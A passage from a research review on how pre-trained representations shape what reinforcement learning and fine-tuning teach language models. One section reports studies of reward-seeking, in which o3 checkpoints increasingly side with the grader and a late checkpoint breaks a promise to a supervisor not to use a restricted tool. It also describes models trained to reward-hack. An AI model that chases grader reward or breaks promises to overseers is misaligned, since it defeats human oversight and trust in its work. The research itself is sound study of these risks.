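Only the "both" prompts call for positive text, so a model that always writes negative text is right on (1 + *p*)/2 of the prompts. A model that follows the spurious feature is right on 1 − *p* of them. When *p* is above one third, always writing negative text earns more reward. At *p* = 0.5, the model that does so is right on 75% of the prompts, and the model that follows the spurious feature is right on 50%.

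A model that could not detect the target would do the same thing and get high reward on spurious-only prompts. So 0.5 is probably the point at which the model abandoned the shortcut, and there is no sign that it had learned to count spaces. Lovering and colleagues also saw more errors at high rates, but the increase was much smaller.

Cruz and colleagues discarded any run that did not reach high reward on "neither" prompts, reasoning that training had not converged and that developers would not use such a model. This filter removes a model that always writes positive text but keeps one that always writes negative text, which then counts as a success on spurious-only prompts. Also requiring high reward on "both" prompts would have excluded the always-negative models.

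### Prompts with only the target feature

Results on target-only prompts varied by pair. In the rating pair, reward on these prompts rose as the model saw more counterexamples, so the model seems to have learned to use the rating. In the pair whose target was an initial hyphen, the model followed the target even with no counterexamples. For the other four pairs, training did not seem to produce the right behaviour on these prompts at any rate of counterexamples.

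Cruz and colleagues suggest that in those pairs, the model may have learned a separate response to each of the three kinds of training prompt. With the dollar and hash signs, for example, it could learn to write positive text when both signs appear, and negative text when only the hash sign or neither sign appears. Those responses don't determine what to write when only the dollar sign appears. They note that the rating pair may be the only one in which specific tokens at specific positions always mark both features, which would make the target easier to single out.

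The hyphen and dollar-sign pairs also provide a small test of whether features compete. The dollar sign alone was easier to learn than the hyphen, at 107 or 127 bits against 159. Yet the hyphen was the target that the model followed without evidence, and the hyphen's rival was practically unlearnable. Predictions based only on the target's difficulty would have given the wrong order. T5's results in the 2021 test suggested the opposite, and one comparison with artificial features is not enough to decide the question.

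### How far the GPT-2 result extends

Cruz and colleagues built the two pairs at the ends of the scale so that one feature would be almost impossible to extract. Both pairs use the same two features, with the roles exchanged. The four pairs in between have ratios from 0.57 to 1.58, and two of those also share their features. Six such points support a general trend, but they cannot show whether dividing the description lengths is better than subtracting them, because both methods rank the pairs identically.

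The ratios were more evenly spread in an experiment with digits. A transformer with 15 million parameters read ten digits and wrote five. It was rewarded for writing an increasing sequence if the target feature was present and a decreasing one otherwise, with a quarter of the full reward for each neighbouring pair in the right order. The targets were the four from the 2021 number sequences, and the spurious feature was again the presence of a 2. With ten possible symbols instead of 50,000, the ratios were 1.01, 0.53, 0.42 and 0.29. For the easiest target, "the number 1 occurs", the model earned more than 0.9 on the conflicting prompts at a spurious-only rate of 0.1. For "the first and last digits are the same", it needed far more evidence.

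The trend also appeared in GPT-2 Large and in a version of the task about toxic text, which used four feature pairs. Because of hardware limits, Cruz and colleagues predicted the large model's behaviour from the small model's description lengths. The trend still held, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who hopes to probe a small model in place of a large one, though these two models are closely related.

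Even GPT-2 Large is tiny by current standards, and every experiment had a single spurious feature. Modern models are rewarded for long tasks such as fixing a program, where the competing features may be whole strategies. *Select and Improve* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for reasoning, found that training can lead a model to use different strategies for different problems, drawing on strategies already present in the pre-training data. Selecting among these strategies sometimes mattered more than improving them. If that holds generally, the model's state before reinforcement learning matters a great deal, but measuring how easily the model detects a feature such as a hyphen may not capture the relevant part of that state.

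### The grader as a competing feature

In almost any reinforcement learning where the automated grader rewards what the developers intended, a model can earn full reward either by doing what they intended or by working out what the grader rewards and doing that. The second is called reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) developed a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* and the longer *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*.

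Reward-seeking differs from reward hacking, which means earning reward through actions the designers did not intend. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026), a co-author of the study, gives the example of a model that could cheat on a programming test but doesn't because a grader would probably notice. Meinke counts this as reward-seeking without reward hacking.

Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned models on invented articles, papers and textbooks, written as though a claim about the grader were true, to change what the models believed. They could instead have stated the grader's preference in the prompt. In one such case, a user asked for a random odd number, a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model returned 4. But models can disbelieve such text or recognise it as a test. GPT-5.5 recognised it as a test and wrote code in the style the user wanted.

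They trained two copies of each model. In one, the documents described a grader that rewards feature *f* and another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, that prefers its opposite. In the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The measure is the difference in how often the copies' outputs show *f*:

$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where *G* is the grader's preference and *D* the other authority's. A model that always sides with the grader scores 1, one that always sides with the other authority scores −1, and one that ignores both scores 0. Using two copies matters because documents about, say, one style of Python loop could make that style more common merely by mentioning it often.

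The main model tested was OpenAI's o3, at several points in a reinforcement-learning run that targeted capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the average gap in the grader's favour tended to grow during the run, though more strongly in some evaluations than in others. Gaps between authorities other than the grader changed comparatively little, so the model had not simply become more responsive to any stated preference.

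In another evaluation, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it could not finish the task without that tool. A late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task, and 9% when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%.

Højmark and colleagues checked the measure on models with known tendencies. The average gap was 33 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and 86 for a copy that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to reward-hack. Højmark and colleagues also trained three copies themselves, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the gaps showed each copy favouring the authority it had been trained to please.

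The invented documents turn ordinary tasks into disambiguating examples, in the sense used for the earlier experiments. The gap shows which feature a trained model uses, much as the linguistic bias score does for grammar. Højmark and colleagues did not probe o3 before reinforcement learning to measure how easily it could learn either feature, so they did not predict their result from extractability.

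The effect may also depend on the model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to reproduce it on OLMo3 checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning and did not find it. This seems at odds with Meinke's view that models are now "pretty convergently" reward-seeking. Perhaps OLMo3's training was too short or too uniform to produce the effect.

### Why varied training might favour a general strategy

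Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that change how often a trait appears, and does not rely on a probe of the pre-trained model. The researchers verified the framework across several training pipelines and models.

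*Physics of RL*, an earlier toy model, puts forward the hypothesis that more diverse training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. A rough count shows why variety could have this effect. Suppose a model trains for 1,000 episodes spread evenly over *N* environments. In each environment it can use a habit that works only there, or a general strategy that works everywhere, and both always earn full reward. It starts by using the general strategy 1% of the time. If we ignore changes in these rates during training, the general strategy is reinforced about 10 times in total, and each habit 990/*N* times:

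| Environments | Reinforcements per habit | Reinforcements of the general strategy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 990 | 10 |
| 100 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1,000 | about 1 | 10 |

With one environment, the habit receives far more reinforcement than the general strategy, because behaviours that are already common get more chances to earn reward. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* illustrates these "rich-get-richer" dynamics. With 1,000 environments, the general strategy receives ten times as much reinforcement as any habit. If the general strategy has a small starting rate *q*, the two receive equal reinforcement when the number of environments, *N*, is about 1/*q*, so a strategy that is ten times rarer needs ten times as many environments.

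The toy model in *Physics of RL* is more detailed but has a similar trade-off. The boundary between the two outcomes is close to a straight line when the starting probability of reward-seeking and the diversity of training are both plotted on logarithmic scales.

The starting rate in these models is similar to extractability in that both describe the model before training and influence what training selects. But researchers can estimate the starting rate by sampling responses, and it may not match what a probe would find. For example, a model might quickly learn to identify what a grader rewards but almost never act on that information before reinforcement learning.

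## New facts built on facts the model already knows

Lovering and colleagues' probe retrained the whole model, so it could not cleanly separate what the model had learned in pre-training from how fast it could learn something new. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, instead probed models with frozen parameters. They also studied a different kind of feature, facts about the world, such as which continent a place is in. They asked which of the facts a model can recall will help it learn new ones.

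They call a fact *active* if it helps the model generalize beyond recalling that fact, and *inert* if the model can recall it but it doesn't help the model generalize in a given task. For example, a model might reliably answer that Munich is in Europe, yet not use this when it learns something new about European places. The same fact could be inert in one task and active in another.

### Relabelled relations

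A relation links subjects to answers, as "is located in" links Paris to Europe. Mehri and Schütze took relations that models had learned in pre-training and gave each answer a random new label, usually the name of an animal. Europe might become "crab" and Asia "zebra", so Paris is paired with "crab" and Tokyo with "zebra". They fine-tuned a model on these labels for some of the places. Each training sentence described an invented book in which every entry has an animal emblem, so the model learned something about a work of fiction rather than a falsehood about Paris.

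The training sentences never mention continents. A model can fit them perfectly either by memorizing a label for each place or by linking each label to a continent it already represents. The difference shows only on places left out of training. If Munich is one of these, the link to its continent implies the label "crab", while the memorized pairs don't determine a label for it.

Each place appeared in four differently worded training sentences, and the test used a fifth wording. Mehri and Schütze updated all of the model's parameters and went through the data 20 times, so each fact appeared 80 times in training. Every model learned its training labels perfectly, so too little training does not explain the failures on new places. The animal names came from a list of 179. For each relation, the researchers removed any name closely related in meaning to the subjects or answers, because it could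 have revealed the label.

### The three measures

All three measures are accuracies. The model or probe chooses among the relation's possible answers, and each answer counts equally in the average, however many subjects have that answer.

- **Generalization** is the fine-tuned model's accuracy on the new labels of held-out subjects.
- **Recall** is the pre-trained model's accuracy on the original relation, such as choosing "Europe" to continue "Paris is located in".
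- **Pre-linearity** is the accuracy with which a linear probe predicts the original answer from the pre-trained model's activations, minus a baseline.

Mehri and Schütze calculated Pre-linearity as follows:

1. They ran the pre-trained model on "Paris is located in" and recorded the activations at the last token of the subject, here "Paris".
2. They reduced these to 16 numbers with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the subjects' activations vary most.
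3. They rescaled the 16 numbers so that each varies equally across subjects, a step called whitening. If *h* is the list of activations and μ its average, the *k*th number is

$$z_k = \frac{v_k^{\top}(h-\mu)}{\sigma_k}$$

where *v*ₖ is the *k*th direction and σₖ is the standard deviation along it.

4. They trained a linear classifier to predict the answer from these numbers, with a small penalty on large weights to limit overfitting.
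5. They scored it by nested cross-validation. They split the fine-tuning subjects into ten parts, and predicted each part with a probe trained on the other nine. Within those nine parts, a further five-way split decided which layer of the model to read.
6. They subtracted the score of a classifier that always gives the most common answer.

With five possible answers, always giving the same one has a balanced accuracy of 0.2, because it is always right when that answer is correct and wrong otherwise. A probe with an accuracy of 0.8 would then have a Pre-linearity of 0.6. None of this uses the held-out subjects, so Pre-linearity is a real forecast. The researchers also fixed the number of components and the penalty strength in advance for all models and relations.

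The probe uses only the top 16 directions of variation, so it completely misses any category that accounts for too little of the variation to influence them. Whitening then removes differences in size among those 16 directions. Pre-linearity therefore reflects a feature's size only crudely, although the experiments on feature size showed that size strongly affects what small networks learn.

### Results for 70 relations

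Mehri and Schütze tested 11 openly available models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, some only pre-trained and others trained further as assistants. Of the 70 relations, 53 came from BEAR, a collection for testing factual knowledge, and 11 from *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (2023), by Hernandez and colleagues. The other six were new and concerned a set of 300 towns. Every relation had at least five answers and 25 fine-tuning subjects.

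Within each model, relations with higher Pre-linearity generalized better. The table gives the correlation (Pearson's *r*), first on its own and then after removing what other properties of the relation could explain:

| Properties controlled for | Lowest of the 11 models | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Recall | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Number of answers | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
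| Number of fine-tuning subjects | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Frequency of the subjects in pre-training text | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| All four | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.82 |

The frequencies are counts from Dolma, an open collection of pre-training text, and only approximate what each model was trained on. The largest model, Qwen3.8-27B, had a correlation of 0.90. Qwen3.5-9B, the only model tested both before and after its assistant training, had a correlation of 0.87 before and 0.90 after. Neither size nor further training made much difference.

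Recall was a weaker predictor, with correlations between 0.63 and 0.74. These fell to between 0.40 and 0.58 when Mehri and Schütze controlled for Pre-linearity. Recall therefore has some predictive value of its own, but much of its apparent predictive value is because relations a model recalls well also tend to be linearly readable.

The random choices in the design hardly affected the result. On the smallest model, MiniCPM5-2B-Base, three runs with different label assignments and training seeds gave correlations of 0.92, 0.93 and 0.92. Replacing the animals with words from 13 other categories, such as artifacts, gave 0.91 to 0.93. Three runs on each of ten models with a set of 17 relations gave correlations from 0.78 to 0.95, a wider range that is unsurprising with so few relations.

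### Which wrong answers the models gave

The correlations show which relations generalize, but the errors give evidence about individual subjects. If a fine-tuned model gives Munich the label "zebra", which stands for Asia, it has in effect answered that Munich is in Asia. Mehri and Schütze translated all 37,571 errors back into original answers and looked for simple explanations of each. An error might match one of the probe's three highest-ranked answers for that subject, or one of the three that the pre-trained model scored highest when asked directly. When several explanations fitted an error, Mehri and Schütze divided the credit among them.

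Some matches happen by chance, especially if a model overuses one label. The researchers estimated how many by shuffling each model's wrong answers among its errors, which preserves how often each label appears but breaks the link between labels and particular subjects.

| Explanation | Share of errors | Share after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Probe's top three answers | 21.5% | 8.8% |
| Pre-trained model's own top three answers | 11.5% | 7.3% |

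The probe's ranking therefore helps predict the fine-tuned model's errors, and does so better than the pre-trained model's own answers. It still predicts individual errors poorly, since its top three answers account for only about a fifth of them.

Peng, An and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Correlation in LM's Compositional Generalization and Hallucination*, predicted some specific errors before fine-tuning. They used thousands of words as X and compared a Llama 3 model's scores for different cities after "X lives in the city of" with its scores for countries after "X lives in the country of". They then fitted a linear map from the city scores to the country scores. When they taught a model new facts about where someone lives, the country changed to match 53.7% of the time, against 0.8% for random guessing. They also tested a subject's chief executive and the same subject's company, a pair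 that the map fitted poorly, and the right company followed only 4.3% of the time.

The map's errors could also predict the model's errors. It linked Indianapolis more strongly to India than to the United States, and a model that had learned that someone lives in Indianapolis placed that person in India. A good linear fit did not guarantee that learning new facts would produce correct answers to related questions. The scores for "X+1=" and "X+2=" were very closely related, mostly because the map linked each number to itself, but learning new sums of the first kind never produced correct answers to the second. Pre-linearity avoids this problem because it counts only correct answers.

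### Why readable facts should spread

A variation on the earlier linear example shows why linear readability could help. Suppose the activations for each European place have two parts: one of size 1 that is unique to the place, and one of size *a* that all European places share. All these parts are at right angles to one another. A linear model starts with weights of zero and trains on *n* European places until its score for "crab" is 1 on each. For a European place it has never seen, the score will be

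$$\frac{n a^2}{1 + n a^2}$$

Every training example strengthens the weight on the shared part, whereas the weight on a unique part grows only when the model trains on that one place. The size of the shared part makes a large difference:

| Size of the shared part | Score after 4 training places | Score after 20 training places |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.83 |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

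In this toy model, "crab" would win even with a score of 0.04 because the other labels score zero, but in a real model other influences could easily outweigh so small a score. Reaching a score of 0.5 takes 1/*a*² training places, which is one if *a* is 1 and a hundred if *a* is 0.1. Memorization and generalization are therefore matters of degree here, and a category that the model represents weakly needs more examples before it has much effect.

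The example also suggests how a model could recall a fact well without being able to build on it. Language models of this type process text from left to right, so in "Paris is located in" the activations at "Paris" cannot depend on later words. The probe can find the continent only if the model computes it from the name alone. Recall is tested after the model has processed a question about the continent, which may have triggered a lookup. A sentence about the emblem of Munich contains no such question, so nothing prompts that lookup. This explanation is plausible, but Mehri and Schütze did not test it directly.

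This fits earlier work on how models store facts. Hernandez and colleagues found that for many relations, the way a model gets from the subject to the answer is close to a linear function of the subject's activations. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) hypothesizes that this linear approximation works to the extent that the answer is already prominent in those activations before the model processes the relation.

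Fine-tuning can also create a shared feature that pre-training did not supply. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave invented people two attributes that always went together, such as a country and a programming language. The training data included the first attribute for everyone but the second for only a fifth of them. The models extended the arbitrary pairing to the rest, sometimes after only four complete examples per group. Among ten candidates, Llama 3 8B ranked the expected programming language an average of 0.77 places from the top, compared with 4.5 for random ranking. For real pairs such as Paris and French, it always ranked the right answer first.

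Huang and colleagues trace this to gradient descent. In a transformer's attention layers, the product of two matrices determines what information the layer passes on. Training the matrices separately favours a product with a small nuclear norm, a measure that is lower when many associations share a few directions. In a one-layer model, this produced one link from each first attribute to the second, which then applied to new people. A version with a single combined matrix did not generalize. Huang and colleagues' training data included the shared attribute for every person, but in Mehri and Schütze's experiment with crabs and zebras, the data never mentioned continents, so the models had to get that information from pre-training.

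### What could explain the correlation instead

The probe and the fine-tuned model learn nearly the same task. Both sort subjects into the same groups, and calling a group "crab" instead of "Europe" makes no difference to a linear classifier. Pre-linearity is a small classifier's test accuracy on this task, and Generalization is a large network's test accuracy on the same task with the groups renamed, so a high correlation between them is less surprising.

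Some groupings would be hard for any learner. One of the town relations divides towns into five population bands, with a town of 39,653 people in the lowest band and one of 42,200 in the next, and no representation is likely to separate such towns reliably. Other answers may be easy to guess from the spelling of a name. Mehri and Schütze dropped two relations about a word's first or last letter for this reason, but a company's name can also hint at where its headquarters are. The four controls only partly address these problems. A probe on an untrained network, or on the spelling of the names alone, would help show how much of the correlation depends on knowledge from pre-training.

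The overlap matters for the claim that linear structure makes facts active. The evidence for that claim is correlational, and showing causation would require changing how readable a fact is while keeping everything else the same. The overlap is harmless if the aim is only to forecast generalization, because a forecast is useful whatever makes it accurate.

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) controlled the pre-training text by training small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then fine-tuned the models to answer questions about half of those people and tested them on the other half. A model trained on one biography per person could reproduce the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. A model trained on five biographies per person, which gave the same facts in different words and orders, answered 96.6%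 correctly.

A nearly linear probe showed a matching change. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the probe could use the activations just after a person's name to predict their employer only about 2% of the time. The model had instead learned to produce the employer from the preceding sentences in the biography. When it had trained on five varied biographies per person, the probe was right nearly every time.

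The model memorized its text well in both cases, but it could use the facts to answer questions only after training on the varied text. Because the facts were the same, the difference can't be due to some facts being harder than others. But the varied text could have changed more than the linear readability of the facts, and the questions covered only the original facts, not new ones built on them. Intervening on a trained model's activations would test the causal claim more directly.

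### Compared with description length

Probe accuracy had no predictive power in the 2021 test, where the models learned nearly every feature almost perfectly. Mehri and Schütze's probe has only 16 numbers per subject and sometimes fewer than 25 subjects to learn from, so its accuracy can vary much more. Description length reflects the whole learning curve, while pre-linearity resembles a single point on it and would miss a difference between two relations that reach the same accuracy at different speeds. Mehri and Schütze did not calculate description lengths, so it is unknown which measure would have predicted generalization better.

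Pre-linearity has the practical advantage of describing a model's activations as they are after pre-training, with no retraining needed. It has worked on more features and much larger models than the 2021 test covered. It also predicts whether a model will extend a pattern to new subjects at all, which the 2021 experiments did not address.

Mehri and Schütze's results do not yet let us predict which of two shared features a model will use. In the relabelled relations, the alternative to using the continent is to memorize each place, and no second category fits the labels equally well. In real fine-tuning data, the examples often share more than one category. They might all be European capital cities, for instance, so that "European" and "capital" fit equally well. Mehri and Schütze also did not vary the number of counterexamples, so their results give no estimate of how much evidence would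 overcome a model's preference.

A researcher could use their town data to test which of two relations a model follows when both fit its training labels. Latitude and population are both known for 235 of the towns, and each is divided into five bands of roughly equal size. If the two are unrelated, about 47 towns should be in the same numbered band for both. The researcher could fine-tune a model on labels for those towns, then test it on the other 188 or so, where latitude and population give different labels. If Pre-linearity predicts feature choice, the model should follow whichever relation has the higher score.

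All the reported correlations compare different relations within one model. If the same relations are easy for every model, each relation's average difficulty across models might predict the results about as well as probing the particular model. Comparing the 11 models on the same relation would begin to test this, though they also differ in size, architecture and training data.

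## Models that differ only in their pre-training seed

Yang and Park (2026), in *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization*, compared 278 small transformers on the same fine-tuning task, whereas Mehri and Schütze compared facts within one model. The transformers differed only in their pre-training seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the data. Yang and Park then altered some models' representations directly to test whether the representations cause the differences in what the models learn.

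### A world of cities

The experiment uses a new version of the artificial world from *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026). This version has 5,175 cities, each with a position on a flat map. The pre-training text contains the results of seven geometric calculations, such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728" for the distance between two cities. It never gives these cities' coordinates, so a model has to work out the layout from the results. Half of the training examples contain coordinates, but only for extra cities invented for that one example. Each model has six layers and trained for 656,000 steps.

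The fine-tuning task was new to the models. Given four cities, they had to state the signed angle between the line from the first to the second and the line from the third to the fourth. An answer within 10° counted as correct, so random guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10. In every fine-tuning example, the four cities were either all in the Americas or all in the rest of the world. The test mixed cities from both groups.

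These training data are ambiguous in the same way as those of the earlier experiments. Suppose a model has a correct map of each group, but its map of the Americas is rotated by 30° relative to the other map. The angle between two American lines is still right because both lines rotate together, but the angle between an American line and a European one is off by 30°. A rule based on this split map therefore fits the training examples as well as a rule based on the true map, and only questions that mix the groups can distinguish the two rules.

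After fine-tuning, the median model scored 0.89 on new questions within the groups. Accuracy across groups ranged from 0.07 to 0.50, although the models' final pre-training losses were all within a 5% band. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 0.30, the level Yang and Park call good or super, and 216 scored no higher than 0.205, which they treat as a failure to generalize. These figures are each model's best accuracy at any point in fine-tuning, and some models had lost much of it by the end.

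The fine-tuning seed mattered less than the pre-training seed. When Yang and Park fine-tuned 43 randomly chosen models ten times each, the choice of pre-trained model accounted for 74% of the variation in accuracy across groups. They also paired the starting weights of each of ten models with the data orders of the other nine and pre-trained the 90 new combinations. A seed's original score did not predict how well its starting weights or its data order would do in a new combination. Developers therefore apparently cannot identify good starting weights before training.

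*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) reports a similar effect in small models trained from scratch on grammar. Models with different seeds did equally well on familiar kinds of sentences but differed on unfamiliar ones. Some settled on a rule about sentence structure, some settled on a rule about word order, and others kept switching between the two.

### What loss and probes could predict

Yang and Park tested several measurements of the pre-trained models as predictors. The last column shows how many of the 15 good models were in the most promising tenth by each measure. Random selection would find one or two.

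| Measurement before fine-tuning | Correlation with accuracy across groups | Good models in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training loss | −0.41 | 2 of 27 |
| Linear probe for the angle | 0.32 | 7 of 27 |
| Summaries of the map's geometry | Between −0.16 and 0.16 | 2 or 3 of 27 |

Models with lower loss generalized better on average, but loss was almost useless for finding the best models. The models still differed when they were matched more closely on loss. Yang and Park fine-tuned 266 of them from the checkpoints where each first reached the same loss, and accuracies ranged from 0.08 to 0.45. The ranking was already close to the final one (*r* = 0.84), and so much steadier than the behaviour that Wen and colleagues saw change between neighbouring checkpoints of one run.

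Loss is an imperfect guide in larger models too. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) pre-trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with different amounts of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training. In one group of models, stronger weight decay gave a slightly worse pre-training loss (2.621 against 2.609) but better results after fine-tuning. The accuracy of linear probes for sentiment and topic correlated strongly with those results. However, Han and colleagues measured how well each model learned its fine-tuning task. In the city world, the median score on that kind of test was 0.89 even though most models failed to generalize.

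The probe in Yang and Park's table needs no fine-tuning. They gave each pre-trained model 2,500 questions from the new task and recorded its activations at the equals sign, just before the answer. They then trained a linear probe to predict the angle from these activations, using only questions within the groups. Like Mehri and Schütze's probe, this probe measures how well a linear model can do the new task with the pre-trained representation.

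As a screening tool, the probe would save a lot of work. Someone who fine-tuned models at random would need to try about 19 to find a good one, compared with about four from the probe's top tenth. But the top tenth missed eight of the 15 good models, and 20 of its 27 models were not good. With so few good models, the data also don't clearly establish that the probe picks them better than loss does. A confidence interval for the difference between the two shares runs from −4 to 41 percentage points.

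The failure of the geometric summaries is more surprising. One of them tested whether a linear probe trained to locate cities in one group could also locate those in the other. This is the obvious measure if the task requires a joint map, but it hardly predicted generalization. Knowing what kind of information a task needs therefore doesn't guarantee an informative choice of probe. Yang and Park did not measure description length, which might have separated the models better than a single probe score.

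### Supplying and copying representations

A correlation between probe results and generalization could have another cause, such as some models training better overall. Yang and Park therefore gave models the cities' correct locations throughout pre-training and fine-tuning. They used a learned linear map to turn each city's true coordinates into a list of 128 numbers, which they added to the model's activations at the end of the city's name in every layer after the first.

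Average accuracy across groups was 0.90 with the true coordinates and 0.17 without them. It was also 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the coordinates among the cities, which gave each city a consistent but wrong position. The shuffled coordinates identify every city just as clearly as the true ones, so the improvement must come from the correct geometry. Models with shuffled coordinates still scored 0.87 within the groups. The experiment used slightly different tasks and training settings, so its 0.17 is not comparable with the scores of the 278 models.

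This is strong evidence that a correct representation is sufficient, but the case is an easy one. The model receives the position of every city and only has to learn to calculate angles, whereas in normal pre-training it also has to learn the map. The next experiment used only representations that models had learned themselves.

In representation distillation, one model, the recipient, learns to reproduce the internal activations of another, the teacher. Yang and Park added a penalty to the recipient's training loss:

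$$\text{total loss} = \text{ordinary loss} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_x \lVert h_5(x) - h_5^{\text{target}}(x)\rVert^2$$

where *h*₅ is the list of activations after the fifth layer, the target is the teacher's activations for the same text, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They first trained the recipient this way on ordinary pre-training text, then kept the penalty on during fine-tuning. For comparison, they trained other copies of the recipient to match the teacher's predictions of the next token instead of its activations.

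| Treatment | Poor model A | Poor model B | Model with separate maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Copying the teacher's predictions | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Copying predictions, five times the weight | 0.11 | 0.10 | not tested |
| Copying the teacher's representation | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.32 |

Copying the teacher's predictions made the recipients' outputs more like the teacher's but did not help them generalize. Before copying, the poor models already agreed with the teacher on the most likely next token 81% of the time, so their outputs showed little of how they differed from the teacher.

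Yang and Park compare this result with subliminal learning, in which a model trained on unrelated text from another model, such as lists of numbers, picks up a trait such as a fondness for cats. This happens only if the two models share a base model. The comparison is loose because the effect may depend on the fine-tuning method. The title of a 2026 paper, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributes it to LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the whole model.

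Yang and Park used 274 of the models as teachers, distilling each one separately into the same poor recipient. The recipient's accuracy rose with the teacher's (*r* = 0.70) when they measured the teacher's accuracy with the restricted form of fine-tuning described below. In a smaller test with 29 teachers, the recipients' gains did not rise with the teachers' accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning (*r* = −0.21). All 274 teachers, including the poor ones, raised the recipient's score at least slightly, so some of the gain must come from the procedure itself.

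The copied representation was also fragile. When Yang and Park removed the penalty before fine-tuning, one recipient reached 0.20 and then fell to 0.13, and the other reached only 0.10. Even with the penalty, the recipients stayed well below the best teachers' 0.40 to 0.50. Evidently, either a single layer's activations don't carry everything that makes a model good, or the recipient can't copy them closely enough.

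### Groups that never met in pre-training

The last column of the table covers models that Yang and Park pre-trained without any statement relating an American city to a city elsewhere. These models learned a separate map for each group, with little to determine how the maps fit together. In 30 fine-tuning runs, they scored between 0.05 and 0.20 across groups. The researchers set the threshold of 0.205 just above these models' best result, so none of them reached it.

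Supplying the missing statements later did not help. Yang and Park trained such models further on all seven original tasks with cities from both groups, and then fine-tuned them on the angle task. Accuracy across groups stayed around 0.11, and none of 25 runs passed the threshold. The two maps came to overlap but did not merge. By contrast, copying the representation of a teacher whose pre-training had mixed the groups raised accuracy to 0.32. The teacher had seen the missing relations, so the information came from its pre-training. Surprisingly, the recipient could use this information when it was supplied as activations but not as ordinary training text.

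Park's original experiments suggest why late training might fail. In a model that learned to state angles, the map was almost fixed after the first 15% of training, although accuracy continued to improve. Park also took a model with a good map of the whole world and fine-tuned it on statements about 100 new cities in the Atlantic. The model could then use the new cities in its other tasks if the statements were about angles, but only for distances if they were about distances. Adding distance statements to another task made a probe trained on the old cities misplace the new ones by nearly ten times as much as it did after fine-tuning without distances.

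A good representation is not enough if the fine-tuning data lead the model to store new information elsewhere. The angle and distance experiments started from the same pre-trained model, so probing that model alone would not reveal whether this will happen.

### Fine-tuning that limits changes to the representation

Nearly all of the 278 models learned the angle task within the groups, including those with poor representations. Yang and Park attribute this to ordinary fine-tuning, which they say reshapes a poor representation until it fits the training examples. Models whose weights changed less tended to generalize better (*r* = −0.40). The difference was in the layers up to the fifth, where the map is, and it was modest, with the weights of the best models changing 5 to 15% less than those of a typical model.

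To test the explanation, they fine-tuned all the models again with the same penalty, but used each model's own earlier activations as the target. They updated the target at intervals, so the representation could change only slowly. Accuracy within the groups now ranged from 0.10 to 0.86, and its correlation with accuracy across groups rose from 0.51 to 0.67. Many poor models could no longer learn the task.

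Ordinary fine-tuning thus hides a difference between models that existed beforehand. A developer who sees high accuracy on held-out examples of the usual kind cannot tell whether the model used what it already represented or changed its representation to suit those examples. With the penalty, a poor model scores low on them. Yang and Park report that an accuracy of 0.70 within the groups is a useful cutoff. A model that generalizes scores higher on this test than one that doesn't about 95% of the time, so the test can identify good models without any questions that mix the groups. It still requires fine-tuning each model. The linear probe doesn't, and its correlation with accuracy across groups was 0.64 under the penalty, twice as high as under ordinary fine-tuning. That makes sense if the probe measures what the original representation supports, because ordinary fine-tuning partly replaces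 that representation.

Two good models generalized less well when Yang and Park made the penalty strong and kept the original activations as a fixed target. They also measured how much of the distance task four models forgot. The penalty cut one model's error by more than half and made no difference to the other three.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (Luo, Lee and colleagues, 2026) seems to contradict the claim that fine-tuning reshapes representations. Luo, Lee and colleagues pre-trained small transformers on an artificial grammar and fine-tuned them on text that used only some of its rules. The models soon stopped using the missing rules in the text they produced, but for a long time they could still interpret text that used them and represented those rules as before. The representations changed only after orders of magnitude more training, as random variation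 in the updates accumulated.

The difference probably comes from what the fine-tuning required. Luo and colleagues' models only had to stop doing something, which they could do with their existing features. A model with a badly arranged map can't do the angle task with its existing features. If this is right, a representation should change most when it doesn't already support the new task, which fits Yang and Park's finding that the poor models changed most.

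### Two-step questions in Pythia

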